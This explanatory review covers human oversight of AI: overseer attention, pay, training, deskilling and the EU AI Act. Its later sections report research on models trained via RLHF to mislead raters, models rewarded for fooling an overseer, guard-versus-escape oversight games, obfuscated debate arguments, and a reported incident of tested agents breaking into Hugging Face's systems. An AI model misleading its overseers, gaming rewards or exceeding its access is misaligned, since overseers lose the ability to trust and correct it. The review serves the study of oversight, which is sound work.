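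| Average time per task | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Confidence after missing an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display helped people find errors faster but didn't help them find more, and it made them more confident when they were wrong. Green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed to this confidence, since the display showed a tick whenever the agent had recorded success. The study had only 12 participants, so it could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy. Still, an organisation that used the time saved to give each overseer more traces would be relying on an improvement that the study didn't find.

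### Three months of reviewing

Short experiments can't show what happens when oversight becomes a regular part of someone's job. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight university tutors who reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. The study examined the tutors' experience of the work and did not measure how many errors they caught.

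The tutors found the workload manageable and had enough freedom in how they worked, but they called the task boring and tedious. They also couldn't tell whether their feedback made any difference. The team used the feedback to change the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to assess its quality first. One tutor said the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", since helping students was the part of the job that mattered.

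The tutors also lacked a shared standard. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can fix this, because someone in charge has to decide how the assistant should behave. Until someone does, concentrating harder would not make the tutors' feedback consistent.

In the last few weeks, the researchers added several features to the interface. The tutors most valued a filter for choosing conversations and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. The filter made the work more stimulating, but overseers might miss faults if they use it to avoid dull conversations. An organisation could let people choose some of their cases and assign the rest at random. Even with the new features, the tutors still doubted whether their feedback mattered.

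### Pay, separate roles and the authority to stop

Paying overseers per task can discourage careful work. If the programmers in the silent-fault study had earned a fixed fee per task, those working at the slower pace of the successful reviews would have made little more than half as much per hour as those working at the pace of the unsuccessful ones. Hourly pay removes this penalty, unless the employer also sets a quota.

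Paying for accuracy is difficult because the employer needs to know the right answers. Bonuses also did not stop Google DeepMind's fact-checkers from over-relying on the AI, or Recchia's freelancers from becoming more confident in the AI's wrong answers. Incentives can also misdirect effort, as when Redwood's contractors looked for the mildest injuries that would count.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers should not benefit from approving the output. Programmers who supervise their own coding agents do benefit, because blocking a command delays their own work. A separate reviewer would not have that incentive but would know less about what the programmer wanted. Using a separate reviewer therefore makes most sense for actions that could harm other people, such as changes to a live system.

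Overseers also need the authority to act on what they find. The tutors could write as much feedback as they liked, but they could not change the assistant. A formal right to halt a system does little good if overseers lose money or miss a target each time they raise a false alarm, because it is then safest for them to let doubtful cases through.

### Exposure to disturbing material

In January 2023, Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture to help OpenAI build a filter for abusive text. The workers, employed through a contractor called Sama, took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, and some told the magazine that the work had left them mentally scarred. Three workers said the target was 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes, while Sama said it was 70.

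Content moderators for social media do similar work with images and video. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by moderators in the United States that the job had damaged their mental health. The settlement is a strong reason for AI developers to plan for such harm, though it doesn't establish how common the harm is.

Red-teamers have to think up abusive requests as well as read the replies, but their experience can be better than that of content moderators. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that people hired to attack its language models generally enjoyed the work and felt motivated by making AI less harmful. They could choose topics they were willing to explore, while moderators working through a queue usually cannot. This choice may have protected them, although their pay, hours and material also differed from the moderators'.

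### Tested and untested remedies

Rest breaks have some experimental support. Mackworth found that people who alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests largely avoided the decline, and that telling them immediately whether they had been right also helped. To help searchers find rare targets, Wolfe's group inserted short periods in which targets were common and searchers got feedback. Searchers then kept a better threshold when targets became rare again. Planted failures could give AI overseers the same kind of practice, but these experiments used dials and pictures, so the results may not apply to reading transcripts.

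A little evidence from AI oversight itself suggests that feedback helps. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks, the share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Participants had also had more practice by then, which may explain some of the increase.

Designers can also reduce the number of interruptions. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them, so the agent can work without asking about each one. On 112 routine tasks, the agent needed fewer responses from the user and succeeded as often as before. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the system held the changes for the user to review. Fewer prompts would improve oversight only if users read the final set of changes more carefully than they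 read the prompts.

Mitchell and colleagues propose, but do not test, further measures for overseers of AI agents, including enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, shared shifts and rewards for careful review. They also suggest monitoring whether review times shrink while approval rates stay the same, which might reveal fading attention. They warn that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Overseers who know they are being timed could also leave a prompt open longer without reading it.

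## Selecting and training overseers and keeping them skilled

Breaks, fair pay and the authority to stop a system help overseers use the skills they have, but each of the three jobs requires different skills. Searching for failures requires persistence and inventiveness. Redwood's contractors were persistent, but a researcher with different ideas found a more serious failure than they did. Reading a model's internals requires being able to turn an output into a hypothesis that a test could prove wrong. Judging outputs requires calibrated doubt, so that judges' confidence matches how often they are right.

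Someone who is good at one of these jobs may be poor at another. A tester who enjoys inventing strange cases may have little patience for judging ordinary ones. Most of the evidence on how individuals differ comes from judging, so choosing people for the other two jobs involves more guesswork.

### Good judges and lucky ones

In the debate experiments by Michael and colleagues, judges were right in 84% of the human debates. The two best judges were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, and every judge in the top half was right at least 90% of the time.

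Luck could partly explain the two judges' perfect records over 36 debates, because the researchers picked out the best judges after seeing the results. Suppose that eight judges each have a true success rate of 84% and hear 18 debates (144 in total, close to the experiment's 154). Each judge then has a 4% chance of a perfect record (0.84¹⁸). There is about a 30% chance that at least one of the eight gets a perfect record, and about a 4% chance that at least two do. Two perfect records are therefore some evidence of real differences in skill. The evidence would be weaker if the two judges had split their 36 debates unevenly, since an average judge who heard only six would get them all right 35% of the time.

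The judges were also an unusual group. Of the 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates on a university debate team, six were on the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. The experiment can't show how much ordinary raters would vary, or which of these backgrounds helped.

A better test of skill is to pick the best judges on one set of cases and see whether they stay ahead on another. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives an example from forecasting. Some amateurs in Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project predicted world events better than many professionals, and these "superforecasters" kept their lead for years. If they had only been lucky, their scores would have fallen back towards the average. Irving and Askell hope researchers can find or train "superjudges" in the same way.

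Comparing overseers' accuracy takes many cases. A researcher would need about 200 verdicts from each of two overseers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between them, at the usual level of statistical significance, if one is right 90% of the time and the other 80%. A few dozen verdicts can identify overseers who are much worse than the rest, but can't reliably rank the good ones.

### Tests that might predict skill

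A short aptitude test would be quicker than 200 trial verdicts. In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four reasoning tests after they had questioned an AI about law, medicine and Lojban. Accuracy on the main task correlated weakly with numeracy (r = 0.25) and with syllogistic reasoning, which involves deciding what follows from two statements (r = 0.15). The other two tests did not correlate significantly with accuracy. Numeracy did not predict any main outcome in fuller models that also accounted for the topic, and neither numeracy nor syllogistic reasoning did in follow-up analyses.

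A correlation of 0.25 means that numeracy accounts for about 6% of the variation in people's scores. But each person answered only four questions, so the scores themselves were very noisy. For someone with a 71% chance of being right each time, luck alone gives a four-question score a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points. Noise of this kind shrinks a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(variance in true accuracy / variance in scores)

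If people's true accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points, measurement noise would shrink the correlation to about 0.4 of its true value, so an observed correlation of 0.25 would correspond to a true one of about 0.6. The experiment therefore doesn't show that numeracy is unimportant, but it also gives no good reason to hire by a maths test. A sample of the work itself would be a safer basis for hiring.

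Irving and Askell suggest scoring such a sample against the verdicts of other judges, of people with more time, or of experts. Other judges' verdicts are the easiest to get, but scoring against them would penalise anyone who noticed what the rest had missed. They also warn that a filter could bias the choice of judges, and that knowing a subject is different from judging arguments about it. They leave open whether good judgement carries over from one subject to another, so an organisation that chose its judges by testing them on short stories would need to test them again on computer code.

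Selection could matter a great deal if debate amplifies judges' strengths and weaknesses. Irving and Askell suspect, though they call it only an intuition, that debate may correct the errors of judges above some threshold and exploit the weaknesses of those below it. They also think that training an advanced system could take thousands or tens of thousands of people. To fill 10,000 posts with the best tenth of applicants, a developer would have to test 100,000 people. If each applicant gave 200 verdicts, the test would require 20 million. Developers hiring on that scale would have to train most of their judges as well as select them.

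### Whether bonuses help

Recchia's team told half of the participants in the first experiment about a £6 bonus, which had no detectable effect. Participants would earn it if an AI that imitated their way of questioning became at least ten percentage points more accurate on 72 similar questions, so the bonus did not reward their own accuracy. Nobody earned it. One person, who had held unusually long conversations, came close by raising the AI's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%, but the best of 192 people will look good by chance even if all their methods are equally useful.

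Bonuses for accuracy did not stop Google DeepMind's fact-checkers or Recchia's freelancers from trusting the AI too much. A bonus can make people try harder, but these overseers went wrong because they couldn't tell which of the AI's claims to doubt.

### Four ways to train judgement

Feedback on cases with known answers is the best-supported training method. The programmers in the silent-fault study fixed more faults after seeing their results, and Google DeepMind's fact-checkers improved with practice, but the evidence from forecasting is better controlled. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) reported that less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning reduced forecasters' error scores by 6% to 11% compared with a control group. Irving and Askell note that a benefit from brief training was still present one to two years later.

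The judges in Michael's study learned the right answer after each debate, yet they remained overconfident when they reported more than 90% certainty. Feedback might help more if it also explained how the judge went wrong, since a judge told only that a verdict was wrong may not realise why. In 17% of the human debates with a wrong verdict, the judge had misread or misinterpreted the question, and in 29% the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition.

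Overseers can also learn where their assistant tends to fail. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar and colleagues tested a program that found the kinds of image on which an AI did badly at spotting traffic lights, described them in words and gave people practice on examples. This training made people working with the AI about 5% more accurate. It helped less when the task was answering questions, and people who were given advice on when to trust the AI, but no practice, became less accurate. Such training goes out of date when the developer replaces the model.

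Knowing an AI's weak points may also make oversight less frustrating. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave four groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student test answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out the AI's strengths and weaknesses and look for points it had awarded unjustly. The workshops recorded participants' opinions of these approaches but did not measure how many errors each one caught.

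A third method is to have overseers state a verdict before they see the AI's. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The method can help overseers avoid the AI's mistakes but can also lead them to reject its correct advice, so it is most useful where the AI is often wrong or its mistakes are especially harmful.

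Giving a verdict before consulting an AI doesn't stop people from deferring to it afterwards. Everyone in Recchia's first experiment gave a probability before talking to the AI, and most then moved towards its answer. The average shift would have taken someone starting at 50% to 83% confidence in that answer if they had not read arguments for both sides, and to 74% if they had. Reading both sides therefore made people defer less, but it didn't make them significantly more accurate overall.

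The last method, weighting verdicts by confidence, changes how an organisation uses judgements and not the judges themselves. AISI distinguishes giving less weight to a rater's hesitant verdicts from giving less weight to raters whose confidence is a poor guide. It cites Bahrami and colleagues, who had pairs of people look for a faint target in *Optimally Interacting Minds* (2010). When two people disagreed, they talked and chose together. Their results fitted a model in which each person shares their confidence and the more confident one prevails:

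pair's sensitivity = (first person's sensitivity + second person's sensitivity) / √2

Two people with sensitivities (d′) of 2.5 and 2.0 would reach about 3.2 together, better than either alone. If the second person's d′ were only 0.8, the pair would reach 2.3, which is worse than the first person alone. By the formula behind these figures, pairing helps only when the weaker person's d′ is at least about 41% of the stronger person's. Below that, the pair does worse because it accepts the weaker person's confidence without adjusting for their lower sensitivity.

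Even good judges can be overconfident. When Michael's judges were at least 95% sure at the end of a human debate, they were right 88% of the time, not much above the 84% for all verdicts. An organisation should therefore check each judge's confidence against cases with known answers, then weight each verdict by how often that judge has been right at that level of confidence.

### Losing skill while using AI

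Overseers may lose the skills they trained for if they then let an AI do that part of the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Some clinics use an AI that marks possible growths on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After its introduction, the AI was on or off depending on the date, so the researchers could compare procedures done without it in the three months before and after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience.

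Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without it. The drop was six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, but adjusting for age and sex did not remove the drop. The detection rate for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

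Critics suggested other causes for the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so a heavier workload could have been responsible (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that case mix, seasonal changes or a general trend could have contributed. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI.

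Even if the AI was responsible, doctors with decades of experience may have started searching differently rather than forgotten in a few months how to recognise an adenoma. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that when a tool reliably does one part of a task, doctors shift their attention to other parts. Another letter cites an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the image when they had AI help. A change of habit would be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge, but patients would be no better off while it lasted.

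A later trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. They measured the share of patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
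|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Inexperienced doctors found more with the AI, but after its removal their rate did not differ significantly from their starting rate. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall to about 23%, so the Norwegian trial can't rule out a moderate loss. It makes a loss as large as the Polish estimate less likely, although the two studies used different AI systems and measures. The Norwegian trial also removed the AI altogether, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days and may have carried habits from one day to the next.

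Early training with AI may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those trained conventionally. The study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so individual talent could easily account for the difference.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults, the skill an overseer of code most needs. Participants who asked the AI to explain things did better than those who mainly had it write the code. The experiment measured learning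 in one session, so it does not show whether using AI erodes skills people already have.

Loss of skill can also make experiments overstate the benefit of AI help. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before they ever use an AI, and regular use lowers their unaided rate to 22%. An AI that brings them back to 28% would seem to add six percentage points if researchers compared that result only with the 22% rate. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors raised this possibility for the control groups in trials of colonoscopy AI. Studies of AI-assisted overseers could have the same problem if the unaided group normally works with the assistant.

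Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Overseers could practise by reviewing some transcripts each week without an AI summary or critique. Audits with the AI would measure the oversight an organisation normally gets, while those without it would show how well people could cope if the assistant failed or misled them.

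### Four conditions and Article 14

Overseers need more than skill. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power (they can change what the system does or its effects), epistemic access (they know enough to recognise a risk and act on it), self-control (they can carry out what they decide) and fitting intentions (they want to reduce the risk).

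By their account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. An organisation therefore can't fairly blame an overseer whose stop button doesn't work. Overseers seem to feel this too. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that in an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash than participants who had one.

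Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for some systems, according to the National Law Review.

| Condition | How an overseer might lack it | Closest requirement in Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The stop button is broken, or colleagues ignore objections | The overseer can override an output and stop the system |
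| Epistemic access | The overseer doesn't know what the system is doing | The overseer can understand the system's limits and interpret its output |
| Self-control | The job is so dull that nobody could keep paying attention | The overseer stays aware of the tendency to rely too much on AI |
| Fitting intentions | The overseer gains from letting doubtful cases through | None |

Article 14 covers power and knowledge best, and a provider can partly build these into a product. Its warning about over-reliance addresses only a small part of self-control, because an overseer can know about the risk of relying too much on the system and still be too tired to resist. Workload and motives depend mostly on the organisation that uses the system. Article 26 requires that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

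Sterz and colleagues require "sufficient" knowledge and Article 26 requires "necessary" competence, but neither they nor Article 14 specifies an adequate hit rate or false alarm rate. Anthropic's testers could read and block each command, yet they approved 86% of the dangerous ones. Checking only their access and authority would not have revealed how many they missed.

The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* argues that the AI Act assumes overseers will stay competent, even though the AI is taking over the practice that keeps them skilled. It calls for rules that require overseers to demonstrate that they can override the system, not just the presence of a reviewer. It gives no pass mark, but regulators could set one by planting failures for overseers to find. For a regulator to be 95% confident that an overseer catches more than 80% of failures, the overseer would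 have to catch at least 45 of 50 planted ones, while keeping false alarms below a stated limit. Overseers would also need to retake the test at intervals, with new planted failures, because a pass is weak evidence of an overseer's skill a year later, after working with AI throughout.

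## Whether human oversight holds up as systems grow more capable

An overseer's pass in an oversight test also goes out of date when the AI changes. The same overseer, with the same skill, may catch fewer of the next model's failures because its mistakes are harder to see or because it produces more work than anyone can read. Developers may also accidentally teach a model to hide its mistakes by training it on the verdicts of people who cannot spot them.

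### Training against the overseer

A model trained on human ratings learns to produce whatever earns a good rating. That is mostly good work if raters can tell good work from bad, but it may be work that only looks good if they can't. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training produces this effect when nobody intends it.

The researchers trained two small language models with automated stand-ins for human raters. The first model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Its stand-in was a reward model fitted to people's judgements, which the researchers built in two versions. The second model wrote programs to solve competition problems. A pilot study had found that people usually checked code with two or three simple tests, so the training rewarded any program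 that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

People then judged outputs from before and after this training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a passage. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Change in overall approval |
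|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Wen and colleagues call an accepted wrong answer a false positive, but for an overseer looking for bad outputs it is a miss. The miss rate rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first row and 18.3 in the last, while the models' accuracy barely improved. A developer who tracked only approval would have concluded that the training had worked.

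The evaluators were as careful after the model was trained as before. They used all three minutes on the passages both times, and averaged 558 seconds on the trained model's programs, compared with 540 before training. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model misled people far less often.

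A white-box detector, which reads a model's activations, did not help either. It had recognised bad programs from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on this model.

Time pressure was severe, at least for the readers, whose passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments) and would take most people around 15 minutes to read. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so the experiment can't show how much extra time would have helped.

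*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* raises a more serious objection. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the passage task never received the passage. The model being trained received so little of it that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. It could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could not have distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so sounding persuasive was almost the only way to score well. When the three reran the experiment, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

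They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of stagnating. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, it learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. They tested only the version with general chatbot preferences and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

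According to Chandna and colleagues, the original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other information. They do not dispute that training on feedback can reward a model for misleading people, and say this has happened in real products that learned from users' reactions.

Their criticism means that the size of the effect on the passage questions is not a reliable guide to ordinary training. It does less to weaken the result as a warning about very capable systems, because raters of those systems may lack the information they need. But unlike the model in this experiment, a capable model would usually know the right answer and could often earn its reward by giving it. The programming result is somewhat more reliable, although about 30% of the problem descriptions were too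 long for the model's input, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

Another experiment separated the effects of different weaknesses in an overseer. The model gave a clue in a simplified version of the word game Codenames, trying to get a guessing program to pick as many of six target words as possible before it picked any of four forbidden ones. The overseer, also a program, predicted the score from the clue. In some runs it ignored two of the forbidden words. In others it considered all four but underestimated how closely two of them matched the clue.

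The researchers sometimes added a reward for fooling the overseer. When a search program chose the clues, this reward cut the true score from 2.16 to 1.12 with the overseer that ignored words. When an AI critic named the dangerous forbidden words, the score was 3.07 with or without the reward. The critic made no difference with the overseer that misjudged words, and the score still fell from 2.25 to 1.16. A trained language model exploited these misjudgments much less, and the score fell only from 2.60 to 2.40.

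The result follows partly from how the researchers programmed the overseers, but the limit it shows on assistance probably applies to people as well. A critic can point out something an overseer has not considered, but the overseer still has to judge its importance correctly.

### A growing capability gap

A model may become too capable for its overseer to check, even if it has never learned to exploit that overseer. People can improve with practice, as Google DeepMind's fact-checkers did, but not as fast as developers release better models. Overseers also lose the advantage of knowing things the model doesn't.

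Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how success depends on the gap. They treated oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent who tries to get past it, and rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the guard has a rating of G and the opponent a rating of H, then

P(guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give the guard a 50% chance. A guard rated 400 points lower wins 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%, of games.

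Each model in the study had three ratings. One was for general ability, taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The other two were for playing the guard and playing the opponent in a particular game. Engels and colleagues expected skill at a game to stay flat while a model was too weak to play properly, rise in a straight line once it could, and level off when it played perfectly. They found roughly this pattern in a counting game with a known winning strategy, then fitted similar curves or straight lines to four games that resemble oversight:

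| Game | What the guard had to do | How skill changed with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a hidden enemy through discussion | Both sides improved, guards faster |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improved, debaters stayed level |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Opponents improved much faster than guards |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Guards improved, opponents stayed level |

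A gap in general ability can therefore matter a lot in one game and little in another. The code game looks worst for the guard, but the more able opponents were more likely to produce a fault that worked, not better at hiding it.

#### Chains of overseers

If a system is too capable for people to oversee directly, they could start with a weak model they trust, use it to oversee a slightly stronger one, then use that model to oversee the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole process succeeds is the product of the chances for each step.

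Whether the smaller gaps make up for the extra links depends on how much the game favours the guard. Suppose that the final system is 400 points more able than the first guard, and that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. The Elo formula gives these chances of success:

| Equal steps in the chain | Game favours neither side | Guard has a 300-point advantage | Guard has a 600-point advantage |
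|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 36.0% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 41.0% | 82.6% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 33.3% | 80.3% |

In a fair game, the chain makes oversight worse because the guard is the weaker player at every step. In a game that favours the guard, two steps are better than one, but four give too many chances to fail. More time, better tools or access to the model's internals could each give the guard that advantage, and in this example they matter much more than the number of steps.

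Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each of their games. With a 400-point gap in general ability, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The rates fell further as the gap widened. Debate's lead is misleading, because a judge who guesses at random is right half of the time, whereas a guard playing at random in the other games almost never wins.

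All of the players were language models, so these percentages do not estimate how often human overseers would succeed. For example, the hidden faults in the code game were often obvious to people, but many guards missed them. The models acted out deception only because they were instructed to, and a model that writes a clever escape plan in a story may be unable to carry it out. People have no Chatbot Arena rating, so nobody can say when a new model will be 400 points ahead of its human overseers.

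People would still have to check the first model in the chain. If they have a 90% chance of getting that right, the whole chain cannot be more than 90% reliable, however reliable the later models are. The calculation treats the links as independent, but mistakes may carry over from one to the next, because a model that has got past its overseer could mislead everyone who later relies on it.

Developers would have to repeat the process for each new generation of models. If each attempt has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that seven in a row succeed is only about 48%, so a success rate that sounds high for one model may be too low if developers keep building stronger ones.

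### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate is supposed to help a less able judge by giving one side a reason to expose the other's mistakes. It can fail if neither side can find a mistake that exists. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report this problem from their tests of debate with human judges and debaters.

In one form of debate, one debater breaks a claim into smaller claims and the opponent picks one to dispute. They repeat this until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. The judge can then decide a very long argument by examining one small part of it, if the opponent picks the right part.

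Suppose a dishonest debater argues in 100 steps that a bridge design is safe. One step is wrong, but neither debater knows which. The honest debater may have good reason to doubt the conclusion, perhaps because a scale model of the bridge collapsed, but still has to pick one step to dispute. If the honest debater picks at random, there is a 1% chance of choosing the faulty step. Otherwise, the judge examines a sound step and decides for the dishonest debater.

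In the obfuscated-arguments problem, a long argument contains a flaw that nobody can locate. The judge can't solve this by rejecting every long argument in which nobody has found a flaw, since a correct argument would look the same. Judging individual steps better would not help either, because the judge never sees the faulty step.

#### Estimating instead of locating

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a way for the honest side to win without finding the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks the claim into smaller ones. Another, the estimator, only has to assign a probability to each. The prover then disputes one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

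In the bridge example, the estimator could give each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being true. The prover can successfully challenge these estimates only if it knows more about some step than the estimator does. Suppose, as a simplification, that the prover wins or loses the difference between the estimate and the truth. If it picks a step at random and says that 99% is too low, it gains one point if it picked one of the 99 sound steps and loses 99 points if it picked the faulty one. On average it gains nothing, so it no longer benefits from confusing everyone.

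The method can fail even when the argument is correct. If the 100 steps are independent and each has a 99% chance of being true, the conclusion has a 37% chance of being true. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 90%. An estimator that can't distinguish 99% from 99.9% therefore can't tell whether to believe the conclusion. The method works for correct arguments only if they are stable, which roughly means that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion much.

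The method's designers say it needs stability "only for usefulness, not safety", because an honest estimator can defeat an incorrect argument even without it. The method therefore protects an overseer against accepting incorrect arguments, but may lead them to reject sound arguments that are fragile. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) states that, given stability, the method guarantees that honest debaters can win with about as much computing power as dishonest ones. It adds that a debater could follow the rules honestly and still reveal information in the transcript that it should have kept private.

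#### What people would have to do

The guarantee is a mathematical result about idealised players, not the outcome of an experiment with human judges. The models would do the splitting and estimating, and people would answer the small questions at the end. Answering these is much easier than judging the whole argument, but the method still depends on correct answers.

It is also unclear whether the arguments that overseers care about can be split into pieces that people can check separately, as a proof can. An argument that a model is safe to release may depend on the way many pieces of weak evidence fit together, and a person who saw only one piece might not know how to interpret it. Researchers could test this in a sandwiching experiment in which people judge only the smallest pieces of an argument.

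Such a test should use well-trained judges and require very high accuracy. An improvement of a few percentage points over unaided judges would be enough to publish, but it would not justify relying on the method for a question that nobody could check another way.

### More output than people can read

AI may produce too much work for people to keep track of, even when they could judge it well. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. The study analyses 196,212 proposed code changes by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

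By the end, the company labelled about 90% of the changes as AI-written. There were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a person's written comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

These shares hide an increase in the amount of reviewing that people did. For every 100 changes in early 2025 there were about 310 by April 2026, which gives the following approximate counts:

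| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All proposed changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment from a person | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by AI | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that went through without human review rose ninefold. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on only about three changes a month while silently approving twice as many, though a silent approval may follow a careful reading. The median length of a change also rose from 35 to 61 lines.

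He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. This is some reassurance about the shift to AI review, but both measures depend on someone noticing a fault, so they miss security holes that nobody has exploited yet and code that will be hard to maintain. The results also come from a single company that was keen on AI and did not limit spending on it.

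Humans could probably still have reviewed every change there. The average active developer proposed 44 changes in April 2026. If each took half an hour to review, each developer would spend about 22 hours a month reviewing, or roughly a seventh of their working time. A company that mainly wants more output may decide against spending that time, but the reason would be its priorities rather than a limit of human ability.

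#### An investigation that nobody could read

A 2026 security incident produced more material than the investigators could read. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand what the agents had done, as described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

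About 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Even if each transcript were only one million tokens long, a person would need around 50 hours to read one and more than 30 working years to read them all. Three people reading ten hours a day would have finished fewer than four transcripts in the time they had.

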